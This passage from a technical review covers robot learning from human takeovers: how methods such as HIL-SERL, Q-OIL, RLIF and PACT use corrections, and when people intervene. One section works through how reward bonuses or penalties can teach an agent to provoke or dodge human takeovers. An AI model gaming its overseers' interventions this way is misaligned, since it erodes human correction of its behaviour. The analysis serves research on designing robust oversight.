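Learning from takeovers requires a person who can do the task, which rules out tasks that people can judge but not do, such as setting the force at every joint of a six-legged robot. Peng and colleagues say that PVP is not applicable where people cannot give demonstrations, and that it assumes the demonstrated actions are always desirable.

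One way to rely less on the person's skill is to learn a reward from the takeovers. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent and took control of its avatar when it was failing. Raters then marked progress and mistakes in a large set of episodes that included these takeovers. The team trained a reward model on the marks, and trained the agents on both its reward and human demonstrations. The agents reached about 92% of the human success rate overall and did better than the average person on some tasks. The takeovers made up only part of the data, so the overall result does not show how much they contributed.

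### Takeovers with a task reward on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined takeovers with a reward for completing the task. Its system, HIL-SERL, trained robot arms on tasks including inserting memory cards into a computer, fitting a timing belt and assembling a shelf.

For each task, the researchers first trained a classifier to recognise success in camera images, typically from 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which took about five minutes to collect. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty in some tasks for using the gripper. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An operator then watches the robot and corrects it with a 3D mouse, often at first and less as it improves. The program stores the operator's corrections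 with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and it draws equally from these two stores during training.

In HIL-SERL, the critic learns the value of every action from the task reward, without a −1 reward for the action the person replaced. The takeovers mainly lead the robot to successes it would rarely find by itself.

The HIL-SERL robots succeeded in every test trial, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training, though the timing belt took six hours. Imitation, which for most tasks meant HG-DAgger with a comparable amount of human help, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. The HIL-SERL robots took 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, so the robot is rewarded for finishing faster than its teacher.

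Luo and colleagues tested three tasks with 200 demonstrations in place of takeovers. Success fell to 48% for inserting a memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Taking over is hard during such a fast movement, and the researchers did not use it for the pan or for a task in which the robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower. A reward can still teach a skill that nobody could correct in real time. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations and the reward, and succeeded every time, compared with 8% for imitation.

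Luo and colleagues advise operators not to repeatedly make long takeovers that finish the task, because these lead the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training. Presumably the critic assigns high values to the states before the takeover, even though only the person could have achieved the success that followed. Li and colleagues also found that long, infrequent takeovers reduced HACO's success rate from 0.83 to 0.40.

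However, HIL-SERL would not correct a misspecified reward. Suppose a person took over the spinning agent and walked it across the grid. The program would record −1 for each forward step, and the critic would learn that the walk is worth −7 while spinning is worth 0. More takeovers would only make that estimate more accurate. The system works because success is easy to recognise in its tasks, and Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when the classifier makes mistakes.

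Researchers also use takeovers to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *FailPoint-X* (2026) describes two such methods. ConRFT learns first from demonstrations, then through reinforcement learning guided by takeovers. RECAP learns from demonstrations, the robot's own experience and human corrections, using estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action was. Other methods leave the original policy unchanged and learn a correction to add to its actions, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026).

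### Using the reward and the person's choice together

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the task reward but also treated each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. They compared their method with earlier ones on a real robot arm, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HACO | Modified PVP | HIL-SERL | OHP-RL |
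|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Push a ball | 26 | 6 | 32 | 36 | 70 |
| Move a sandbag | 12 | 4 | 34 | 16 | 68 |

Because the reward was small, Mo and colleagues had to lower PVP's label to 0.1 and apply it only to the first step of each takeover. They attribute HACO's near-total failure to its lack of a reward, though HACO had also done badly when its own developers reran it. A test of their own method, OHP-RL, is more convincing. Without the part that learns from the reward, OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34% of trials.

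The bell task also shows how a takeover can convey preferences that the reward leaves out. The robot should press the bell from above, but it is rewarded only for success. When it learned without the person's preferences, it tended to rush and often moved sideways close to the bell, which risks tipping it over. When it learned with those preferences, it came down from above.

OHP-RL decides in each state how strongly the person's preference should count. In the states where a person took over, the target for this weight is

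σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, agent's current action)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the critic rates both actions equally, the target is 0.5. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two values can differ by about 1 at most, so the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73.

This lets the agent outperform a clumsy teacher, but it relies on a critic that learned from the written reward. If that reward omits something the person cares about, the critic may rate the agent's action above the person's correction. The corrections that are most needed would then have the least influence. The bell task did not test this problem, because a robot that knocks the bell over also fails to earn the reward.

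## When people step in and how good their corrections are

Methods that learn from takeovers usually assume that people step in when the agent's action is bad, that their own actions are good, and that they approve of any action they don't interrupt. PVP, which labels the person's action +1 and the agent's −1, relies on all three. Recordings of real supervisors only partly fit these assumptions.

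### What prompts a takeover

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps. To score the steps, the researchers trained a reference agent for each task and rewarded it only for success. The agent's value estimates, Q* for actions and V* for states, are higher the sooner the robot can succeed.

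Recent progress predicted takeovers much better than the quality of single actions did. People tended to take over after a stretch in which V* had levelled off or fallen. If they were reacting to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have scored worse when someone took over, but compared with the best available action, they scored about the same whether or not anyone did.

The paper also reports that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

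Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of takeovers, which compares the current state with the state k steps earlier:

P(takeover) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The probabilities α and β come from how often people took over in the recordings. The best fit was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. If a robot stands still for nine steps, its value changes by zero, which is above the threshold δ, so the fitted model responds to a clear loss of value rather than a stall.

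The researchers then tested how well the model predicts takeovers. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

| Simulated supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Takes over when the current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Takes over after a loss of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

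The model based on recent progress predicted takeovers best, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Recent progress therefore explains only part of when people take over.

A simulated supervisor can still be useful if learning algorithms rank in the same order with it as with real supervisors. Four people trained agents with six algorithms on two tasks, and the progress-based model reproduced the order of the algorithms' final success, while the other two models did not. HG-DAgger did better with a simulated supervisor that reacted to bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better with one that took over at random. Comparisons of takeover methods in simulation may therefore depend on when the simulated supervisor steps in.

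The perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method and a different group of four people might have produced a different order.

### What silence means

*Q-OIL*'s finding implies that people often take over some time after the trouble starts. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes this delay to tolerance. The person steps in when the accumulated error passes a threshold, which a single serious error can do at once. If the threshold is 1 and the robot's error is 0.3 per step, the person takes over at the fourth step. A method that treats not intervening as approval would count the first three steps as good.

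People differ in how long they let a robot struggle before stepping in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same four recordings and could step in once in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who knew the robot better and gave it more time to free itself. An expert who hasn't stepped in may therefore be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. However, only five of the participants were experienced users.

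How competent a robot seems can also affect when people correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) predicted that people would trust a competent robot and keep expecting it to succeed until it was too late to correct a failure. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that people in that study instead tended to step in sooner when the robot seemed competent, sometimes when no correction was necessary. One person can therefore correct a robot action that another would let pass, even if both want the same outcome.

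### Preferences from before and after a takeover

If trouble builds up before a person takes over, the preceding steps contain information that most methods ignore. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. It turns each correction into comparisons, much as PBRR does with whole episodes, and trains a network to give the preferred side a higher value.

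For the steps after the takeover, they assumed that people prefer their own correction to the robot's planned motion. One version compares the two motions as wholes, and another divides each into 30 points and compares them point by point.

The researchers tested two hypotheses about the steps before the takeover. Under the first, the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in. Under the second, it rises to a peak and then falls, as it might if the robot reached for the right object and then fumbled it. Suppose the robot passes through states 1 to 5 and the person stops it at 5. A steady decline ranks state 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 4 and 4 above 5. If the value peaks at 3, the first two comparisons are reversed. The peak's position isn't recorded, so the program alternates between estimating it and retraining the network.

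Wang and Fitzgerald could not observe the values in people's heads, so they tested the networks on two other tasks. In goal inference, the network inferred where the person wanted the object to go. The score is the KL divergence between the inferred probabilities and a target centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. In correction forecasting, a second network used the recent values to predict how many seconds remained before the person took over. The figures below come from the experiments they used to choose their settings.

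| Source of the comparisons | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole correction over whole plan | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| After: point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The robot's behavior before a takeover was the best guide to when people would step in, while their own actions afterward best indicated their goal. In the final comparison, a combination of the point-by-point and steady-decline networks did about as well as the better of the two on each task. The timing of takeovers also depended on how the values changed over time. When the researchers shuffled the order of the recent values, forecasts got worse for five of the six models tested.

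One of those models was an adaptation of MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025). MILE learns what the person would prefer the robot to do and what the person expects it to do. It assumes that a takeover becomes likely when the preferred behaviour is better than the expected behaviour by more than some threshold, so a person who expects the robot to correct itself may wait. The adapted version did significantly worse than the combined method on both tasks. However, Wang and Fitzgerald had changed it to learn values instead of a policy, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original trains robots.

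The better results for steady decline are a problem for PVP. In the parked van example, PVP gave the two steps before the takeover values of 0.81 and 0.9, which rise as the car approaches the van. People's takeovers fit better with values that fall as the car gets closer.

But Wang and Fitzgerald's study does not show that a robot could discover an unknown objective this way. Training used the true goal of each task, and the forecasts covered only motions that someone corrected, so the study did not test whether it is possible to predict when a person will stay silent. They have not yet used the learned values to train a robot.

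### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured the quality of people's actions during takeovers. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a state n steps from success has a value of γⁿ, so a logarithm turns a value back into a number of steps. They divided the number of steps to success after the person's action by the number after the best action:

suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

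With γ at 0.99, for example, a value of 0.547 means success is 60 steps away and a value of 0.818 means it is 20 steps away, which gives a score of 3. The best action scores 1. The average was 1.91 for people's demonstrations and 3.16 for their actions during takeovers. The ratio magnifies small delays close to the goal, so takeovers did not necessarily make the task take three times as long. Wasting two steps when success is one step away also gives a score of 3.

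Other measures support the same conclusion. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and in 30% they moved the robot further from success. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. If these values are right, PVP's labels would favour the wrong action in up to 48% of a participant's corrections.

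People's corrections also differed from what the agents learned. In the same states, the final policies chose actions with values at least as high as those of the person's actions. The people and the policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they had often found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A policy that copies some of the person's actions and keeps some of its own may mix two solutions that only work separately.

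All of these scores depend on the task reward, which measures only how soon the robot succeeds. If the reward omits a glass on the table, someone who steers slowly around the glass gets a bad score. An action that scores badly may therefore be the most informative one for correcting the reward, but the scores alone can't distinguish it from clumsiness.

Some corrections are clumsy, however. In *ROVE* (2026), operators controlled a humanoid robot with their whole bodies through motion capture. Even skilled operators hesitated after taking over, pulled the robot's hands back or needed time to adjust to its posture. When the researchers trained HG-DAgger on these corrections, the robot learned to hesitate too. It did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations at both wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster.

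The researchers' method separates the adjustment phase from the recovery that follows, and trains a critic to estimate what the better recoveries can achieve rather than the average recovery. After three rounds of collecting data and retraining, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

### Using corrections to limit the search

An agent can learn from a correction without copying it. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues started with a robot policy that handled most of a task but often failed at the part that needed precision. They left this policy unchanged and trained a small correction to add to its actions. During eight to ten runs per task, a person nudged the robot with a handheld controller whenever it needed help.

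Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), uses these nudges in three steps:

1. A classifier learns to recognise the five steps before a nudge. The robot may change its actions only when the classifier detects such a moment.
2. The program finds the two or three combinations of joint movements that account for at least 96% of the squared size of the nudges. The robot may only make changes along these directions.
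3. The robot practises by itself, trying changes both ways along each direction, and learns from the task reward which ones help.

The researchers compared ARC with a network that imitates the nudges. The table shows successes in 12 trials.

| Task | Original policy | Imitating the nudges | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

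Imitation succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 for the unchanged policy and 27 for ARC. It fell below the unchanged policy mostly because it did much worse on the tray task. But ARC also had two rounds of practice with a reward, and its movements were restricted, while the imitating network could move all seven joints freely. Singh and colleagues trained another imitating network with ARC's restrictions. Its changes were different from ARC's and mostly larger, but they report no success rates for it, so the experiment does not show how much of ARC's advantage came from each difference.

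The timing of the training data also mattered. A classifier trained on the steps before the nudges activated in all ten new runs without a person, but one trained on states during the nudges never activated, probably because the nudges had already moved the robot into states it didn't reach alone.

ARC keeps the place and direction of the person's nudges but uses the reward to choose the action. Like OHP-RL, it can therefore learn the wrong change if the reward omits what the person was trying to teach.

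### Reading a correction as evidence about the reward

A correction can also change the reward itself. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down because they worry that the mug will break. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing.

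Bajcsy and colleagues instead assume that people push because the robot's reward is wrong. The reward for a motion ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up features such as height above the table and θ contains their weights. Only the person knows the right weights. Pushing takes effort, so a push suggests that the change is worth it, though the model allows for mistakes.

The program first bends the planned motion ξ_R in the direction of the push, which gives an estimate of the motion the person wants, ξ_H. It then updates the weights:

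θ_new = θ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Suppose the weight on height is 0, the planned motion has a total height of 10 and the push lowers it to 6. With α at 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 10) = −0.4. The robot now loses reward for height, so it plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

In one study, ten participants used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from pushes than one that returned to its plan. The learning robot also came closer to the desired motion. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find the learning robot easier to predict.

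This test was favourable because Bajcsy and colleagues gave the robot the two features relevant to each task and showed participants the motion they should aim for. In practice, people may also change features by accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that users' corrections are often noisy, and they adapted the approach to reduce unintended learning.

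### When the robot lacks the relevant feature

The update above assumes that some set of weights can express what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when none can. The robot in the study has a weight for distance from the table but none for the angle of a cup. When a person twists the arm to keep the cup upright, the arm also moves slightly up or down. The robot attributes the correction to distance from the table, changes that weight and begins to move erratically.

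Their remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain each push. The program calculates the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

confidence = k / [2λ (‖actual push‖² − ‖weakest push‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. With both set to 1, if someone pushes down with a strength of 5 and the same change in height needed a push of at least 4.9, the confidence is about 0.51. If they push mostly sideways with a strength of 5 and a downward push of 1 would have changed the height just as much, the confidence is about 0.02, so they were probably trying to change something other than height.

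The program converts this confidence into a probability that the known features explain the push, and changes the weights less when that probability is low. In a test with 12 people, the confidence was significantly higher when they were correcting a feature that the robot knew about. Ignoring a push it can't explain keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but somebody still has to add the missing feature before the robot can learn the right one.

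Correlated features can also mislead the estimate. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot so that it kept a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot's features included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. Some people also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and from one of these demonstrations the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. It would then avoid the laptop even in a room where that brought the coffee closer to the person.

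The opposite error can also occur. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations were sensible but looked poor, because the best motion by the robot's definition was to lower the cup to the table immediately. Combining all 12 demonstrations resolved this case.

### When the person is wrong about the agent

Treating a correction as evidence still assumes the person understands what the agent's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so the reward they write makes the agent press the wrong one.

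In this framework, people expect the agent to reach some states or avoid others, and they write a reward that would meet those expectations if their beliefs about the agent were correct. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal under it in the real environment violates an expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward works in both the environment the person imagines and the real one. The agent should therefore try to satisfy the expectations directly instead of searching for a single correct reward.

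The proof uses the switch example, in which any reward the supervisor would accept must favour the unsafe switch, because the supervisor believes it is safe. The proof relies on the reward being for pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work under either belief, so a designer can sometimes prevent the problem by writing the reward differently.

A takeover could not correct this error, because the supervisor would press the wrong switch themselves. PVP would label that action +1, and the timing and steadiness of the takeover would not reveal the mistake.

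Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm queries the person instead. It first finds the best policies for the written reward in the environment as the person imagines it. If all of these policies visit a state, the person may want the agent to reach it, and if none of them do, the person may want the agent to avoid it. The algorithm then searches for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the real environment. If there is none, it queries the person about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this square?"

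In grid worlds with up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size. Its policies violated no expectations, whereas those from a simplified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six on average. However, a program, not a person, answered the questions, always correctly, and the algorithm started with an accurate model of the person's mistaken beliefs. With a real supervisor, it would first have to learn what that person believes.

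## Keeping the agent from seeking or dodging takeovers

The agent can learn about the task from a takeover, but its own actions also affect how likely a takeover is. If the training signal rewards takeovers, the agent can learn to cause them, and if the signal penalises them, the agent can learn to prevent them without getting better at the task. The agent doesn't need a concept of a supervisor for this, because the critic only has to learn that some actions lead to takeovers more often than others.

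### How a bonus can reward a mistake

Before settling on PVP's value labels, Peng and colleagues considered a simpler scheme that gives a reward of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's proposed action. The −1 was unusable because a Bellman update needs the state that follows an action, and during a takeover the state that would have followed the agent's action is unknown. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing, however much help it received. Peng and colleagues explain that it could collect the most reward by always misbehaving, so that the person always kept control.

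Suppose a robot is 50 steps from completing a task worth 1, with γ at 0.99. If it acts well, its next action is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61. If it makes a mistake, the person takes over on the next step and success comes after 70 steps. The first step of the takeover earns a bonus of 1. An ordinary critic passes this bonus back one step, so the mistake is worth 0.99 from the bonus plus 0.49 from the eventual success, a total of 1.48, which is more than twice the value of acting well.

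A smaller bonus does not reliably solve the problem, because takeovers usually last more than one step. If each of ten steps earns a bonus of 0.1, the mistake still gets 0.95 in credit for the takeover.

### Q-OIL's two critics

*Q-OIL* pays a bonus anyway. Because people's corrections are often clumsy but still point in a useful direction, the method encourages the agent to explore near them without having to copy them exactly. To keep the bonus away from the preceding mistake, it trains two critics with different targets:

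- Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is zero outside takeovers, and a′ is the action that the agent's own policy chooses in the next state. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, with a weak additional pull towards imitating the person. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The example has the following values, assuming the agent has learned to repeat the person's correction.

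| Action | One critic with the bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting well, with no takeover | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The mistake before the takeover | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The person's correction | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The optimistic critic still favours the correction once the robot is in trouble, but it no longer favours getting into trouble.

In simulated robot tasks, a version with a single critic did worse as the bonus increased, while the version with two critics remained stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. A toy example on a 20 by 20 grid showed why. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to the goal. These tests measured progress on the task, not how often the agent provoked a takeover, so they are more direct evidence that the bonus spreads than that this causes misbehaviour.

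The bonus is meant to fade by itself as takeovers become a smaller share of the stored steps. But a correction that the agent never repeats on its own keeps its full bonus in the data, so some bias may remain in the states where people stepped in. A neural network may also extend the bonus to similar states.

### Q-OIL with simulated and real supervisors

With a simulated supervisor that reacts to lost progress, Q-OIL reached higher success rates in fewer steps than the other methods on three manipulation tasks. When four people trained agents on two of the tasks, Q-OIL again performed best and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps.

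On a real robot arm, one person supervised training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

The most informative comparison is with BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Both methods learned corrections to the same pretrained policy for a two-armed robot.

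| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success without help (30 trials) | 0% | 50% |
| | Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker | Success without help (10 trials) | 30% | 70% |
| | Training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bonus does not seem to have taught the robot to seek takeovers here, since it would then have needed more of them. But the figures apparently come from one training run per method and task, and one run can easily beat another by luck.

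### RLIF penalises the step before a takeover

The opposite approach trains the agent to avoid takeovers. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) ignore the task reward and give −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. They argue that detecting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. A safety driver may prevent a collision by slamming on the brakes, but the car should learn to avoid situations that require this rather than copy the braking.

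In the parked van example, where the person takes over at C, RLIF puts the −1 on the step from B to C, which PVP had given a value of 0.9. The agent can therefore learn to leave the lane earlier, even if the person steered poorly at C.

However, any behaviour that nobody interrupts earns 0, the highest possible return, so the supervisor must step in when the robot does nothing as well as when it does something wrong. For example, a car that blocks an on-ramp outside the supervisor's view would earn 0.

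Luo, Dong and colleagues prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the best possible true return, and V is the learned policy's true return. V_act is the return the person would get by acting alone. V_judge is the return of the policy whose values the person uses to judge the agent. It can be much higher than V_act, since someone who drives poorly may still judge driving well. The person steps in when, by those values, their own action is better than the agent's by more than δ. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's own policy and the policy used for judging.

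Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so returns can reach 100. Suppose also that the judging policy's return is 5 below the best possible, the person's own actions fall 30 short, δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. RLIF's policy can then fall at most 5 + 5 = 10 short. The equivalent limit for DAgger, which copies the person's actions, is 30 + 5 = 35. Both limits are worst cases, so DAgger's actual shortfall may be smaller.

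The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The person must step in with a probability above 50% when the gap exceeds δ, and with a correspondingly low probability otherwise.
- The judging policy and the person's own policy must be among those that do best at avoiding takeovers.
- Training must find a policy that is optimal for the takeover penalty.

The first condition makes the decision depend only on the current state and action. But the people in *Q-OIL*'s study mostly reacted to a loss of progress over several steps.

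In simulation, RLIF could greatly outperform its expert teacher. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to move forward, the expert scored about 15% of the reference score, RLIF 108%, and HG-DAgger 25%. The simulated supervisor used a separate value function to decide when to step in, and RLIF did worse when that function was less accurate.

When takeovers came at random times, RLIF's average score fell from 78% to 35% in a task where a robot hand turns a pen. In Hopper it fell only from 109% to 91%, so the timing of takeovers cannot have been RLIF's only source of information there.

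With a human operator, RLIF taught a real robot arm to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in every test. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of tests. But when four people used RLIF in *Q-OIL*'s simulated tasks, it failed to learn within the step limit. The two studies used different tasks and supervisors, so they do not show which difference mattered.

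### Res-HIL spreads and caps the penalty

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) kept the task reward and made the penalty much smaller. A frozen policy trained on demonstrations generates each movement, and the robot learns a correction to add to it. The robot gets a reward of 10 for success and loses 2 for failure. When the person takes over, the program deducts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before the takeover, 0.03 from the one before that and 0.018 from the third.

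Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized, so the total takeover penalty is at most about 0.2, a tenth of the penalty for failing. A robot that avoids necessary help and then fails therefore loses far more reward than it would have lost by accepting the help. The cap also means that a third takeover adds no penalty.

The critic still passes the reward for success back across the takeover. If γ is 0.97 and the person completes the task 20 steps later, the last step before the takeover gets 5.4 in credit and a penalty of only 0.05. So the penalty mainly matters when the robot chooses between actions of nearly equal value.

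The penalty still seems to have made a large difference. On the easiest of five tasks, inserting a peg, Res-HIL reached 100% success after eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached only 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Iavorskaia and colleagues did not repeat this test on the harder tasks. Removing the imitation of the person's corrections hurt performance more, leaving success at 20%.

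Res-HIL succeeded in at least 88% of trials on each of the five tasks, while HIL-SERL never completed either of two cable-routing tasks. But Res-HIL began with a policy that could already do part of the work, so this comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

Takeovers did not eliminate a shortcut in another task, where the robot had to insert a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL did this in 84% of trials, but in the rest it pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. Res-HIL inserted the lid correctly every time, perhaps because its starting policy had learned the sequence from demonstrations.

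### PACT looks for the bad stretch

Res-HIL always penalises the same number of steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to find where the trouble began. Their method, PACT, has three parts:

1. A network learns from 20 successful demonstrations to estimate what fraction of the task is complete.
2. After an episode with a takeover, the program looks for a point at which estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The bad stretch runs from there until progress has started to recover or the person takes over.
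3. The program lowers the critic's targets within this stretch.

The size of the reduction depends on how the critic rates the two actions at the moment of the takeover:

A = max(Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

Suppose the critic scores the agent's action 0.8 and the person's 0.6, so A is 0.2. PACT subtracts the full 0.2 at the end of the stretch, about 0.04 halfway through and 0.01 at the start. If the critic already scores the person's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing. Because a takeover has no fixed penalty, the agent gains less from avoiding takeovers for their own sake.

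When the critic prefers the agent's action to the person's, OHP-RL gives the person's preference less weight, while PACT makes its largest changes. PACT can therefore correct a critic that has learned from an incomplete reward, but it will also follow bad corrections. In *Q-OIL*'s study, the person's action was often worse than the robot's.

Across five real-robot tasks, PACT succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and humans controlled 32.3% of steps, down from 47.1%. In the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10% to 62.5%. After 30 minutes on an insertion task, the full method succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 60% without the change to the critic's targets.

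Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates for the bad stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high in all five tasks and PACT's were too low, and PACT's error was larger in four of the five. PACT's low estimates are not necessarily a fault, because the returns include successes that the person brought about, and the robot alone would have earned less.

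One weakness of PACT is that its progress estimate assumes progress rises steadily, so PACT could treat a necessary step backwards as a mistake, such as withdrawing a peg to realign it.

### ForceRFT stops value at the takeover

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForceRFT*, deal with undeserved credit more simply. Their critic learns only from the robot's own steps, with the target

y = r + γ c Q(s′, a′),

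where c is 0 if a takeover follows and 1 otherwise. A success that comes after the person steps in therefore gives no credit to the earlier steps. In the first example, the mistake would be worth 0 instead of the 0.49 that the task critic gave it. The person's steps train the policy through imitation alone.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a takeover is thus worth the same as a failure. The same rule could make takeovers attractive under other rewards. In the 5 by 5 grid, where the full walk earns −7, an agent whose supervisor took over after the first step would earn −1, because the remaining penalties would not count.

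The idea comes from *TORL-VLA* (2026), which found that cutting off the credit helped the agent open a latched box. *TORL-VLA* assumes that takeovers reliably indicate a coming failure, so if the person steps in unnecessarily, the rule removes credit from good steps.

ForceRFT inserted a plug in 25 of 30 trials, placed a ring on a peg in 27 and wiped a whiteboard clean in 11. A version that only imitated the person's corrections succeeded in 19, 22 and 8 trials. The difference supports learning from the robot's own results, but it does not show the effect of the cut alone, because the imitating version had no value learning.

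### Where each method puts the blame

| Method | Last step before the takeover | Earlier steps | Credit if the person completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-OIL | No penalty | No penalty | Passes back in full |
| RLIF | −1 | Only what the critic passes back | None, since there is no task reward |
| Res-HIL | −0.05 | −0.03 and −0.018, then nothing | Passes back in full |
| PACT | A reduction if it is in the bad stretch and the critic preferred the agent's action | Smaller reductions towards the start of the stretch | Passes back, minus the reductions |
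| ForceRFT | Its own reward, normally 0 | Discounted from that 0 | None |

The evidence on human timing favours assigning blame to more than one step, since people usually intervene some time after the trouble begins. Res-HIL's three steps cover 0.43 seconds at its control rate of seven steps per second. That roughly matches human reaction time but is too short when the robot has been stuck for a while. PACT can cover a longer period if its progress estimate is right. RLIF relies on the critic to pass the blame back to earlier steps. As with PVP's −1, this stops once the critic gives a high value to some way out of the later state.

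### Learning rules that ignore being overridden

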